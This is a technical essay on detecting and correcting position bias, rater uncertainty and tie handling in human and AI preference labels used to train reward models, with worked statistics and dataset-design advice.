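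*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which language models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. In the 27 runs that recorded position, the models picked the first text between 10.9 and 92.3 per cent of the time. The rate sometimes also varied between runs of the same model. GPT-3.5 picked the first film summary 11 per cent of the time in one run and 49 per cent in another, on the same test and the same day. One batch of swapped pairs may therefore not show a judge's usual behaviour.

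Swapping can also reduce the number of labels needed, because the difference in content cancels out within each pair. If raters pick the same position twice on 20 per cent of pairs, about 360 swapped pairs, or 720 judgements, are enough to detect a 53.3 per cent share. If they choose at random every time, they pick the same position twice on half of the pairs, and the developer again needs about 1,800 judgements. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which uses swapped pairs to test AI judges, counts each pair as one observation, since counting both orders separately would double the apparent sample. It also reports the pairs whose verdict changed, because an average over both orders would hide them.

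Graded verdicts allow a finer split. Take a scale on which positive numbers mean that the first response is better. Let s(A,B) be the score when A comes first and s(B,A) the score when B comes first. Then

content part = ½ × [s(A,B) - s(B,A)]

order part = ½ × [s(A,B) + s(B,A)]

The two scores can come from different groups of raters, so that nobody judges a pair twice and remembers their first judgment. Suppose positive scores favour the answer shown first. One group sees the doctor's answer to the surgery question first and gives an average score of +1.2, while another sees the model's answer first and averages -0.4. The content part is then 0.8 in favour of the doctor's answer, and the order part is 0.4 in favour of whichever answer came first. With only a few raters on one pair, the order part is mostly chance, but its average over many pairs measures how far raters lean toward one position.

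Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, used this split to correct an earlier version of the paper. That version reported that a small network picked the reply people preferred 95.2 per cent of the time, but the test always put the preferred reply first. When Kirin reran the test, the network scored 94.9 per cent with the preferred reply first, 19.2 per cent with it second, and 64.7 per cent when the scores from both orders were combined.

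The earlier version included a swap test on 100 pairs. The scores for the two orders had a correlation of -0.94, which seemed to show that the network followed the content. But adding a constant to every score does not change a correlation, and the network was adding 1.26 on average in favour of the first reply. A developer who tests human raters could make the same mistake by reporting the correlation without checking the average score.

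### Adding order to the Bradley-Terry model

A developer who can't collect new labels may still be able to separate position from quality with a statistical model. Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley-Terry model in 1977 to allow for order effects such as home advantage in sport. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, applies their model to chess, where White moves first. For preference labels it becomes

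log-odds that A wins = rA - rB + b × x

where x is 1 if A came first and -1 if it came second. A positive b means that raters lean towards the first response. At b = 0.5, the first of two equal responses wins 62 per cent of the time. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes free software that fits a model of this kind.

Most preference datasets compare each response only once, so rA and rB usually have to be scores for the models that wrote the responses. The method works if each model appeared in both positions reasonably often, even if not equally often. If one model always came second, no analysis could separate the effect of its quality from the effect of its position. With enough variation in position and a record of which model wrote each response, the method could test whether the imbalance in HelpSteer2-Preference arises because stronger models appeared in one position more often.

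It is better to estimate b for each rater, because a single value will miss raters whose opposite biases cancel out. Leaving out the order term also makes a biased rater look less perceptive. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, studied this in AI judges, using "sensitivity" for how strongly a judge's choices respond to differences in quality. When responses are close in quality, leaving out position multiplies the estimated sensitivity by about 1 - D², where D is the first position's share minus the second's for two equal responses. A judge that picks the first of two equal responses 90 per cent of the time has a D of 0.8, so its estimated sensitivity would be only about 36 per cent of the real value. Balancing the order doesn't prevent this. At b = 0.5 the factor is 0.94, which is why the fitted gap shrank from 1 to 0.94 in the earlier example of position bias under random order.

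A developer who drops the least sensitive raters may therefore drop some who can tell good responses from bad. In one dataset, adding the order term moved the judge Mixtral-8x7B from 19th to 15th place out of 20. But a DeepSeek model that picked the first response in more than 99 per cent of its swapped judgements still showed no sensitivity to quality in a test that allowed for its bias.

Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, tested a similar idea on human raters. In their model, a rater sometimes judges by quality and otherwise by irrelevant features such as position, much as in the guessing account from psychology. They used 13,856 comparisons by 624 people of which of two passages was harder to read. Their model ranked the passages more accurately than the alternatives did, which they take as a sign of real position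 bias in the data.

They then added simulated raters who always picked the first passage, until there were as many of these as real raters. Only their model kept its accuracy. An older model that estimates each rater's reliability treated the simulated raters as people answering at random, because it had no way to represent a preference for one position. But the real raters had judged only about 22 pairs each. With so few labels, a rater's observed share for one position has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so a list of individual "biased raters" would include many who had favored one position by chance.

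### Is the lean larger when raters are unsure?

Linking bias to uncertainty requires letting the order effect vary between pairs. The term b becomes b + c × u, where u is 1 for a close pair and 0 for any other. A positive c means that the order effect is stronger for close pairs. Glickman similarly lets White's advantage in chess depend on the average strength of the two players.

Even a constant lean toward one position shifts choice percentages more on close pairs than on pairs with a wide quality gap, so a larger shift on close pairs doesn't show that the lean itself is larger. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that position bias in an AI judge of speech recordings grew as the recordings became closer in quality, but a judge with the same lean on every pair would show this pattern too. Measuring the lean in log-odds avoids this problem, because a constant lean b has the same size at every quality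 gap.

Even on the log-odds scale, the closeness of two responses is a poor measure of how unsure the rater was. The rater in the earlier worked example guesses only when undecided and picks "first" in 70 per cent of those guesses. That rater's order effect in log-odds is 0.42 when the responses are equal, 0.41 at a gap of 2 and 0.42 at a gap of 4. The test would therefore detect no interaction between order and gap, even though every biased label came from a guess.

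Lack of knowledge can even reverse the result. Suppose that, at every gap, a fifth of the labels come from people who can't judge the pair and click "first" 70 per cent of the time, while the other raters favour neither position. The order effect then rises from 0.16 for equal responses to 0.26 at a gap of 2 and 0.41 at a gap of 4. The surgery question is an example.

The variable u should therefore measure the rater's doubt as directly as possible. A developer could ask raters how well they know the topic before the responses appear, so that position can't affect the answer. If the responses are shown in random order, the developer can then compare how often raters who know the topic and raters who don't choose the first response. If the rates are 50 and 60 per cent respectively, and a fifth of the labels come from raters who don't know the topic, about 1,200 labels in total would be enough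 to detect the difference.

Preference strength can also help detect the bias. If raters simply added a constant to their rating of the response in one position, the strong verdicts would be more lopsided than the slight ones, just as they would be if the responses in that position were generally better. An imbalance mainly among slight verdicts, in data with random order, would therefore be fairly good evidence that position matters more when raters see little difference. HelpSteer2-Preference shows this pattern, but its response order isn't random. Its helpfulness scores also give a rough measure of how close two responses are. Wang and colleagues report that raters still consistently preferred one response in 45.5 per cent of the pairs with equal scores, and a new project could check which position won those pairs.

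### Repeating and rewording items

Repeated items show whether a rater has a settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeats in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated AI responses with a slider. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave an identical response to an identical prompt scores at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. They classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as opinions formed on the spot, four as task errors and one as a real but unsettled preference.

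One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The first rater probably had no view about the greeting, while the second may have seen the answer as balanced one time and evasive the next. The first rater's score of 50 could also mean that they didn't move the slider.

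These 44 cases can't show how common such changes are, because the researchers selected them for their large differences. The categories also depend on the researchers' judgement of what the content was about. They report that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude, but they called inconsistencies non-attitudes largely because the content gave people nothing to have a view on.

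Rewording a prompt tests whether raters respond to its meaning or to how it sounds, as with the three reworded PluriHarms requests discussed earlier. A related check uses pairs in which one prompt is clearly more harmful than the other. On four such pairs from PluriHarms, raters scored the less harmful prompt as more harmful by over 15 points in 7.9 per cent of 392 comparisons. Differences in wording don't explain these errors well, since a rater who understood both prompts should still have ranked them correctly.

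Asking raters to judge the same items twice is a poor way to find the direction of a bias. If a rater calls an item safe one month and unsafe the next, there is one answer of each kind, whichever way the rater leans. Repeating a pair of responses in the same order also can't reveal a preference for the first or second position, so a developer should repeat some pairs in the same order and others in reverse. If raters change which response they prefer on 20 per cent of the pairs repeated in the same order and 30 per cent of the reversed pairs, the extra 10 percentage points are an effect of order.

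Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating about 5 per cent of items as an affordable minimum. In a project with 10,000 comparisons, that would be 500 repeats. If every repeat showed the two responses in reverse order, 500 could be enough to detect a lean as large as the one in HelpSteer2-Preference, provided raters were otherwise fairly consistent.

Asking a rater the same question again will not reveal some faults, however many times it is done. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give consistent answers, and so will one who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive".

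### Which way does each rater err?

For safety labels, a developer can compare a rater's answers with trusted ones. The table of results, often called a confusion table, separates false alarms from missed harms. Here is an imaginary rater who labelled 200 items:

| Trusted label | Rater said "safe" | Rater said "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Safe (100 items) | 70 | 30 |
| Unsafe (100 items) | 5 | 95 |

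This rater is right 82.5 per cent of the time, and 30 of the 35 errors are false alarms. Another rater with 18 false alarms and 17 missed harms would have the same accuracy but almost no directional bias.

The table also shows how reliable each answer is. When safe and unsafe items are equally common, an item this rater calls safe is safe 93 per cent of the time, but an item the rater calls unsafe is unsafe only 76 per cent of the time. If three such raters label an item independently, and two call it unsafe while one calls it safe, the item still has a 58 per cent chance of being safe, despite the majority label.

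Developers rarely have trusted labels for a whole dataset. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each rater's error rates without them. It starts with a provisional label for each item, such as the majority's answer, and builds a table for each rater of how often they give each label for each true label. It then uses the tables to estimate how likely each possible label is to be the true one for each item, rebuilds the tables from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

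The method can detect a rater who leans towards "unsafe" more than the others do, but not a lean that all the raters share. Suppose nearly everyone flags harmless chemistry questions because they sound dangerous. The method will label those questions unsafe, score the raters who flagged them as accurate, and count a chemist's "safe" ratings as mistakes.

AI judges show how much evaluators' errors can overlap. Mikhailov and colleagues found that in 8.9 per cent of comparisons, the five best judges in their test all agreed with each other but disagreed with the human rater. In 57 per cent of these cases, the judges picked a winner where the human saw a tie. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best judge alone.

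Finding a shared bias therefore requires some answers from outside the group, such as experts' labels. These need to cover difficult items of both kinds, because easy ones mainly test attention. About 80 safe items per rater are enough to estimate a false-alarm rate of 30 per cent to within 10 points. To see whether doubt causes the errors, the developer can make one table for items on which the rater reported doubt and another for the rest. A rater who is cautious only when unsure will show the bias mainly in the first table, while one with strict standards will show it in both.

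### Tracking how raters read

Raters may not notice or admit their doubt, so some researchers look for it in the raters' behaviour. In their mouse-tracking study, de Langis and colleagues found that going back and forth between the responses was linked to disagreement, but returning to any part of the text was more common among raters who agreed. This suggests that rereading can be a sign of care as well as doubt.

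Raters who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315, and moved between sections slightly more often. These differences are too small to identify which individual labels came from unsure raters. Raters reread the two responses just as often whether or not they were similar in meaning, which is another reason not to treat similarity as a measure of doubt.

Reading traces are more useful for comparing groups of labels. For example, each position's share of the labels can be compared between back-and-forth trials and all other trials. With about 520 labels from back-and-forth trials and 2,400 from the others, this comparison would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points.

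The traces also show which response a rater read first, which may not be the one on the left of the screen. That could help distinguish a preference for the first response read from a preference for a particular button. However, some people in a pilot study complained that the mouse tracking slowed them down.

### What a dataset needs to record

Most of these tests are impossible if the developer discards the necessary information. A dataset should record at least the following for every label:

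- The order in which the rater saw the responses. As Liu and colleagues point out, relabelling the winner as A erases the information about position.
- An anonymous code for the rater. Without it, nobody can estimate individual leans, match repeated answers or build confusion tables.
- The time when the item appeared and the time when the rater answered. These show how long each judgement took, how far apart repeats were and whether the lean grew during a session.
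- The strength of the preference, or whether the rater declared a tie, before any averaging or rounding. Once a developer reduces the verdicts to a winner and a loser, slight preferences look the same as strong ones.

If the tool proposed a label or set a slider's starting point, the dataset should also include that default, because a developer can't measure a lean towards it otherwise. The dataset should also include the name of the model that wrote each response, which a developer needs to fit the order-term model when the order was not fully random.

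## Should raters be allowed to say they are unsure?

A dataset can record doubt only if the task gives raters a way to express it, such as a tie, a skip button or a "don't know" option. Some developers leave these out because they expect raters to use them to avoid work. Others argue that a rater who can't tell which response is better shouldn't have to pick one, since the guess will look like a judgement.

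### Does a forced choice make raters look harder?

Wang and colleagues left the tie option out of HelpSteer2-Preference for this reason, but they didn't compare their design with one that allowed ties. The dataset therefore can't show whether raters looked harder without it.

Raters showed consistent preferences in 45.5 per cent of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. This seems to support forcing them to choose, but guessing could produce a similar figure because the researchers used only the three most similar verdicts for each pair. If every rater picks a side at random and clicks "slightly better", at least three verdicts will match 25 per cent of the time with three raters, 62.5 per cent with four and 100 per cent with five.

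Forcing a choice also left many pairs without a clear winner. The researchers removed about 30 per cent of the pairs because their verdicts were widely spread or averaged zero. Agreement between raters rose from 0.489 to 0.878 only after the researchers removed these pairs and the outlying verdicts on the others.

Surveys provide better evidence for forcing a choice. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments from three household surveys and found that "no opinion" options appealed most to the people with the least education. According to a summary in Elkjær and Wlezien's *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024), offering the option reduced the number of usable answers without improving their quality. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that the option encourages satisficing, because some people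 who could have worked out an opinion choose it to avoid the effort. Many survey organisations now leave it out.

The link with education is inconclusive, since people with less schooling may also be more likely to have no opinion. The finding that the answers got no better is stronger evidence that the option didn't remove mostly guesses, because removing guesses should have made the remaining answers more reliable.

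### "Don't know" in an online experiment

Elkjær and Wlezien tested the option again with 4,810 American adults from Prolific. They asked everyone about eight policies and showed a random half "don't know" as a possible answer. People in both groups could skip any question. The group without the "don't know" option skipped 10 of 19,240 questions, while the group with it gave no opinion on 2,868, or 15 per cent. A labelling project that lets raters skip questions but doesn't show "don't know" beside the other answers may therefore collect very little information about their doubts.

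People used "don't know" most on unfamiliar subjects. It made up 38.5 per cent of answers on the estate tax and 20 per cent on capital gains tax, compared with about 6 to 13 per cent on the other issues. Offering the option increased non-answers by more than 20 percentage points among the people who knew least about politics and by about 10 points among those who knew most.

Leaving out the "don't know" option had little effect on the overall balance of opinion, which moved by an average of one point (p = 0.12). The effect was larger among people who got at most one of five political knowledge questions right. They split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax when they had to choose, but only 39 per cent of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep it when "don't know" was allowed. Their answers also moved by 5.6 points on an infrastructure law and 7.2 on abortion. On three of the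 eight issues, answers did not shift in the expected direction.

Elkjær and Wlezien predicted that people without an opinion would choose at random and pull the result towards 50–50. The experiment doesn't show that these choices were random, because the researchers shuffled the order of "support" and "oppose", so people who always picked the first answer would have produced the same even split.

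Support for keeping the estate tax rose from 39 to almost 50 per cent, more than evenly split guesses would easily explain. If half of the least informed group had no opinion and their guesses split evenly, support would have risen only to about 44.5 per cent. The guessers may have favoured keeping things as they were, which is one of the shortcuts that satisficing theory predicts. But the margin of error is wide enough that their guesses may have split evenly.

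### What an undecided button does to the lean

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana compared response formats in simulations. They created 2,000 sets of true values for imaginary participants, including how each one perceives the stimuli and where the band of indecision begins and ends. Each participant compared stimuli at each of 11 levels, 40 times in each order, for a total of 880 judgements per format. The researchers then tried to recover the true values from these judgements.

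Estimates were most accurate when participants could answer "first", "second" or "undecided", and generally least accurate when they had to choose "first" or "second". A format with only "same" and "different" came in between. The forced choice was especially poor for locating the band, because forced answers look almost the same whether the band is wide or absent. Every format used the same number of judgements, so allowing "undecided" improved the estimates without requiring more data.

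However, the simulated participants follow the indecision model and, apart from occasional slips in some runs, report being undecided whenever they are. The simulations therefore don't test the objection that real people press the button to save effort. They also assume that a band exists, and experiments with simple stimuli have cast doubt on that.

The benefit depends on the source of the lean. The table shows how often three imaginary raters pick the first of two equal responses:

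| Rater | "First", forced choice | "First" among decided answers, with an undecided button | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band from -1 to 1, 70% of guesses "first" | 60.4% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Band from -0.5 to 1.5, guesses split evenly | 60.9% | 71.5% | 49.4% |
| No band, cut-off at 0.373 | 60.4% | 60.4% | 0% |

The undecided button eliminates the first rater's lean. It increases the second rater's lean, because the evenly split guesses had been diluting the imbalance between the boundaries. It doesn't affect the third rater, who has no band. A developer who adds an undecided option therefore still needs to randomise the order and check each position's share.

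### What does a tie mean?

Raters declare ties fairly often when they can. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) describes 13,952 comparisons of written arguments in which people declared a tie 14.4 per cent of the time on logic and 17.6 per cent on rhetoric. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) reports that in one set of about 100,800 Chatbot Arena votes, 16 per cent were ties and 11.5 per cent were "both are bad".

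But a tie option doesn't stop people from choosing between two poor answers. In PARIKSHA, the study of Indian languages, raters had a single button for "equally good/bad". Watts and colleagues found that when raters judged that both responses contained made-up information, they still picked a winner in 53 per cent of comparisons, and an AI judge did so in 87 per cent. Some of these choices may have been reasonable, since one inaccurate answer can be better written or less misleading than another.

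In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they provided the "tie" and "both are bad" buttons partly for voters who are unsure. Voters can also keep chatting with the two models until they see a difference. But researchers who analyse these votes usually treat a tie as evidence that the two models are equally good.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, question that assumption. They went through three Arena datasets in order and predicted each vote from the models' ratings at that point. When ties no longer changed the ratings, predictions improved by about 0.5 to 3 per cent, depending on the rating system. Ignoring the same number of votes at random had no such benefit.

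They also had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37 per cent more likely on the easiest prompts and 35 per cent more likely on the most objective ones, while the gap between the models' ratings made almost no difference. If two models both correctly name the capital of France, a voter who declares a tie isn't unsure.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) did find that ties are more common when two models are closely matched. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median tie rate was 11.4 per cent. It rose to 21.1 per cent among pairs whose decisive votes split 60 to 40 or closer. Tang and colleagues probably counted "both are bad" votes as ties, since ties made up 30 to 40 per cent of the votes in their data, while Lee's lower rate suggests that he did not. Lee also measured closeness from the votes between the two models,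 whereas Tang and colleagues used each model's overall rating.

Similar wording is another reason for ties. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that versions of the same model tied in 44 per cent of votes, compared with 35 per cent for unrelated models. But when voters picked a winner between two versions, their choices were more one-sided than the models' overall scores predicted. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7 per cent of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, although results against other models implied 60.3 per cent. Similar answers differ in only a few details, so a voter who notices a difference may have a clear reason to choose. This gives some support to the idea that looking harder helps with close pairs, but it doesn't show what the voters who declared ties would have chosen.

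A vote of "both are bad" expresses dissatisfaction with both answers, which has little to do with whether the rater can tell them apart. Chen and colleagues tracked votes on pairs of unchanged models and found that the share of "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share of ties stayed the same, and the extra votes came from people who would earlier have picked a winner, apparently because voters had become harder to satisfy.

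Researchers handle these votes in several ways:

- *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* leaves out both kinds in its main analysis.
- *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) excludes "both are bad" and counts a tie as half a win for each model.
- *CoArena* (2026) records "both unacceptable" as a separate label because it describes quality, but treats it as a tie when calculating ratings.

The half-win rule dates back to the nineteenth century, when Gustav Fechner, a founder of experimental psychology, recommended dividing undecided answers equally. The rule makes sense if the voter judged the two answers equal, but a voter who couldn't judge them hasn't provided evidence that they are equal. None of these studies asked voters why they had declared a tie. A new project could record the reason with separate buttons for "equally good", "both bad" and "I can't judge this".

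### Unsure options can remove the hard items

An unsure option can introduce its own bias, because raters will use it more often on some kinds of items than on others. Suppose 300 of 1,000 comparisons are hard, and raters skip half of the hard ones and 5 per cent of the others. Hard comparisons then make up 18 per cent of the remaining data instead of 30 per cent. If most of them concern medicine or law, the reward model will be trained on fewer examples from the subjects where mistakes matter most.

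The people who do answer a hard question may also be wrong. In a hypothetical group of 100 laypeople who see the surgery question, 15 know that the doctor is right, 25 confidently but mistakenly prefer the model's answer, and 60 are unsure. If everyone must choose and the unsure people split evenly, 55 per cent choose the model's answer. If the unsure people skip the question, that rises to 62.5 per cent of those who answer, because the guesses no longer pull the result towards an even split.

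Some people may also use the option to hide a view. Elkjær and Wlezien cite Adam Berinsky's finding that a "don't know" option biased surveys on racial integration because it let people avoid giving socially unacceptable answers. Similarly, a safety rater who finds a crude joke harmless but doesn't want to say so could click "unsure". The remaining labels would then make the joke look more harmful than raters think it is.

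### Asking for a choice and a confidence rating

A task can require raters to choose and then ask how sure they are. This keeps every item in the dataset and lets developers see which way unsure raters lean, which they can't see when raters click "unsure" instead of choosing.

The weakness of asking people how sure they are after they choose is that they may not admit their doubts. In Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment, some people were offered a "don't know" option and others were not, and everyone who gave an opinion then rated their confidence. On the estate tax, 79 per cent of those who gave an opinion said they were fairly or extremely sure. Even if all the doubt came from people without the "don't know" option, at most about a third of that group can have reported it. That is fewer than the 38.5 per cent who chose "don't know" when they could. Either some people used the option despite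 having an opinion, as Krosnick and colleagues would expect, or some people who had to choose overstated their confidence, and the experiment can't show which.

One participant first chose "don't know" on a question about the estate tax and later had to answer the same question without that option. The participant wrote to the researchers, asking them to treat the second answer as "forced and therefore invalid". A confidence rating lets such people report their doubt, as long as it doesn't mix doubt with preference strength, as the lowest grade in Llama 2's scale does. Asking separately how much better the response is and how sure the rater is would avoid this problem.

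### Paying raters to skip

Raters who earn money only for completed items have a reason to guess. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment rule that makes skipping worthwhile when a rater's confidence is below a chosen level. The developer hides a few test questions with known answers among the items. In the basic version, each correct answer to a test question doubles the pay, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. Shah and Zhou prove that their rule is the only one that encourages honest skipping while paying nothing to someone who gets every attempted test question wrong.

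Doubling the pay for each correct answer is too generous when raters choose between two responses. A pure guess is right half the time, so on average it pays as much as skipping. To make raters skip whenever their confidence is below T, the developer should instead multiply the pay by 1/T for each correct answer. For a threshold of 75 per cent, the multiplier is 4/3.

Suppose the pay starts at 27 cents and there are three test questions. A rater who gets the first two right has 48 cents. Answering the third correctly would bring the total to 64 cents, and a mistake would lose everything:

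| Chance of being right on the third question | Pay after skipping | Average pay after answering |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48 cents | 32 cents |
| 60% | 48 cents | 38.4 cents |
| 75% | 48 cents | 48 cents |
| 90% | 48 cents | 57.6 cents |

The rule works only if raters know how confident they should be and care about their average pay. A rater who dislikes the risk of losing 48 cents will skip even when 80 per cent sure. A rater who firmly believes something false will answer and lose everything.

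A further difficulty is that many preference pairs have no known right answer. A developer could score raters against an expert's choice. But if experts split 60 to 40 on a pair, even an excellent rater has only a 60 per cent chance of matching the expert, and does best by skipping. Paying for skips in this way would therefore remove close pairs as well as guesses.

### Choosing a format

A forced choice is better for close pairs that raters are competent to judge, such as two drafts of a cover letter, as long as the order is randomized for each rater. A task meant to measure which way unsure raters lean should force a choice and also ask how confident they are.

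An unsure option is better than a forced choice when the rater lacks knowledge that somebody else has, especially if guesses are likely to favour confident wording or refusals, since shuffling the order of the responses won't cancel those biases. The option should appear beside the other answers, and the developer needs experts to label the items that raters mark as unsure. If no experts are available, a forced choice with a confidence rating at least keeps the hard items in the dataset and flags some of the doubtful labels.

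A separate tie button is worth adding when two responses may really be equal, as when they come from two versions of the same model. In safety work, content that a rater marks "unsure" should go to a second reviewer. If the developer just deletes those items, borderline cases will be the least represented in the filter's training data.

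## Does weighting labels by confidence remove the bias?

Developers who know how sure raters were can give doubtful labels less weight in training. This confidence weighting reduces directional bias if the doubtful labels are more biased and the confident labels are mostly right. Researchers who have tried it on preference labels have mostly measured the reward model's accuracy, not whether the bias remains. Accuracy can rise while a bias towards refusals or confident wording persists.

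### Putting preference strength into the loss

The plain Bradley-Terry loss for one label is -log s(gap), where s is the Bradley-Terry formula and the gap is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. Suppose raters also record a strength m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A developer can use it in several ways:

- The scaled loss is -m × log s(gap), so one "much better" label counts as much as three "slightly better" labels.
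- The margin loss, which Meta used for Llama 2, is -log s(gap - m). It stays high until the chosen response leads by more than m.
- The soft-label loss is -z × log s(gap) - (1 - z) × log s(-gap), where z is the share of people assumed to prefer the chosen response. It might be 0.75 for "slightly better" and 1 for "better".

Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss and compared it with the plain and margin losses on HelpSteer2-Preference in 2024. They scored the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with an agreed better response. The last column shows models that had first learned to predict the dataset's helpfulness scores:

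| Loss | Overall | Hard chat pairs | Safety pairs | Overall, after learning helpfulness scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss did best overall, by about a point. The safety scores are weak evidence about bias, because many of the safety pairs compare a refusal with an answer to an unsafe request. A reward model that had learned to favour refusals would do well on such pairs.

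Soft labels also improved accuracy in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. A small Llama model scored 76.7 per cent on RewardBench when it learned from binary labels, 80.2 per cent with three grades and 81.0 per cent with five. The researchers generated these labels from another reward model's scores and made them correct on average, so the labels had no directional bias to remove.

The effect of each loss on a biased set of labels is easy to calculate. Suppose two responses are equally good, but unsure raters choose one of them 70 per cent of the time and always call it "slightly better". The correct gap is zero. A reward model that fits these labels exactly will learn the following gap:

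| Loss | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| Plain | 0.85 |
| Scaled, m = 1 | 0.85 |
| Soft label, z = 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Margin, m = 1 | 1.43 |

The soft label halves the error, the margin makes it much larger, and the scaled loss leaves it unchanged, because multiplying the loss for every label on a pair by the same number does not change which gap fits best. Scaling helps only when more confident labels, on this pair or similar ones, favor the opposite direction, and there are no such labels on a subject that none of the raters understand.

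Some developers let the model predict ties as well. In the Rao-Kupper model, an extension of Bradley-Terry from 1967, the probability that A wins is

exp(rA)/(exp(rA) + λ × exp(rB))

and the formula for B is the mirror image. Whatever probability remains goes to a tie. With λ = 1.5, two equal responses each win 40 per cent of the time and tie in the other 20 per cent. Since λ treats both sides alike, the model can represent undecided raters but not a preference for one side among those who guess.

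*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* argues that the extra parameter is unnecessary and that a tie can be given a soft label of 0.5. When ties made up a quarter of the training data, accuracy on similar pairs rose by about a point. On RewardBench, the results for different shares of ties were mixed.

### Can response time replace a strength rating?

Faster choices often go with stronger preferences, so a developer could estimate strength without asking for it. The usual theory is the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence that accumulates with random fluctuations until it reaches a barrier. There is one barrier for each response, at equal distances from the starting point. The evidence drifts towards the better response at a rate equal to the quality gap. If each barrier is one unit away, then

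P(A chosen) = 1/(1 + exp(-2 × gap))

mean time = tanh(gap)/gap

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent and the mean time is 1 when the gap is zero. Without the times, this is the Bradley-Terry model in different units. With them, if a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as -1, the gap equals the mean choice divided by the mean time.

| Quality gap | Better response chosen | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
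| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 59.9% | 0.99 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Raters choose the better response almost every time whether the gap is 2 or 4, but they take half as long at 4. Between gaps of 0 and 0.2, the time barely changes. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also found, in theory and simulations, that response times added useful information about strong preferences and little about weak ones. Response times are therefore least informative on the close pairs where raters are most often unsure.

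*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) introduces a loss that uses both choices and response times. The loss is designed so that small errors in estimating the mean response time have little effect on the learned scores. It beat choice-only training in the paper's experiments. One of these used pairs of AI-generated images, but its choices and response times were simulated.

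Kaufmann and colleagues make weaker assumptions in ResponseRank. They sort each rater's choices from fastest to slowest and train the reward model to give the faster choices larger reward gaps. On synthetic data with simulated response times, their method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training using 61 to 83 per cent of the data.

The results on real labels were less encouraging. MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of AI responses, records how long raters took and how strong they said their preferences were. Response time performed poorly, perhaps because raters also had to explain and categorise their choices. Using stated strength raised the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 0.6 percentage points, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.414). Using agreement among the four raters raised it by 3.0 points.

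Agreement between raters is a risky measure of preference strength if unsure raters share a bias, because unanimous verdicts exaggerate that bias. Weighting labels by agreement, the signal that improved accuracy most, would then give the most weight to the most skewed labels.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response time for a different purpose, to estimate the average preference of people who disagree, without knowing who gave which answer. Pooled choices alone can give a distorted average, however many there are. The researchers tested their method on 13,793 decisions in which 98 people chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match in direction, the estimate that used response times scored about 0.998 and the estimate from choices alone scored about 0.994.

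*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses response time to help a model adapt to new kinds of raters. Both 2026 methods assume that raters start halfway between the two barriers, so neither has a term for bias towards one side.

Such a lean could also make fast choices misleading. Suppose an unsure rater sees no difference between a refusal and an answer but starts 40 per cent of the way towards the refusal's barrier. This rater chooses the refusal 70 per cent of the time. Those choices take 0.68 on average, while choosing the answer takes 1.21 because the evidence has further to go. A method that treats fast choices as strong preferences will therefore give the refusals extra weight. Dividing the mean choice by the mean time gives the refusal a lead of 0.48, compared with 0.42 from the choices alone and a true gap of zero.

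### Does the lean fall in HelpSteer2-Preference?

HelpSteer2-Preference offers a rough test, because Response 2's advantage was largest among slight preferences. A developer could drop those tasks or give them less weight. The table compares the results for tasks with a winner. Its last column shows how many equally weighted labels would estimate Response 2's share as precisely:

| Treatment | Share going to Response 2 | Equivalent labels |
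|---|---|---|
| Count every task equally | 53.3% | 100% |
| Weight by strength (1, 2 or 3) | 52.3% | 84% |
| Drop slight preferences | 51.6% | 57% |

Based on the mean and standard deviation that Wang and colleagues published, weighting labels by confidence removes a little under a third of Response 2's surplus over 50 per cent. Dropping the slight preferences removes about half of the surplus but discards 43 per cent of the decided tasks. This leaves a surplus of 1.6 points, and chance alone would produce one at least that large, for either response, about one time in twenty.

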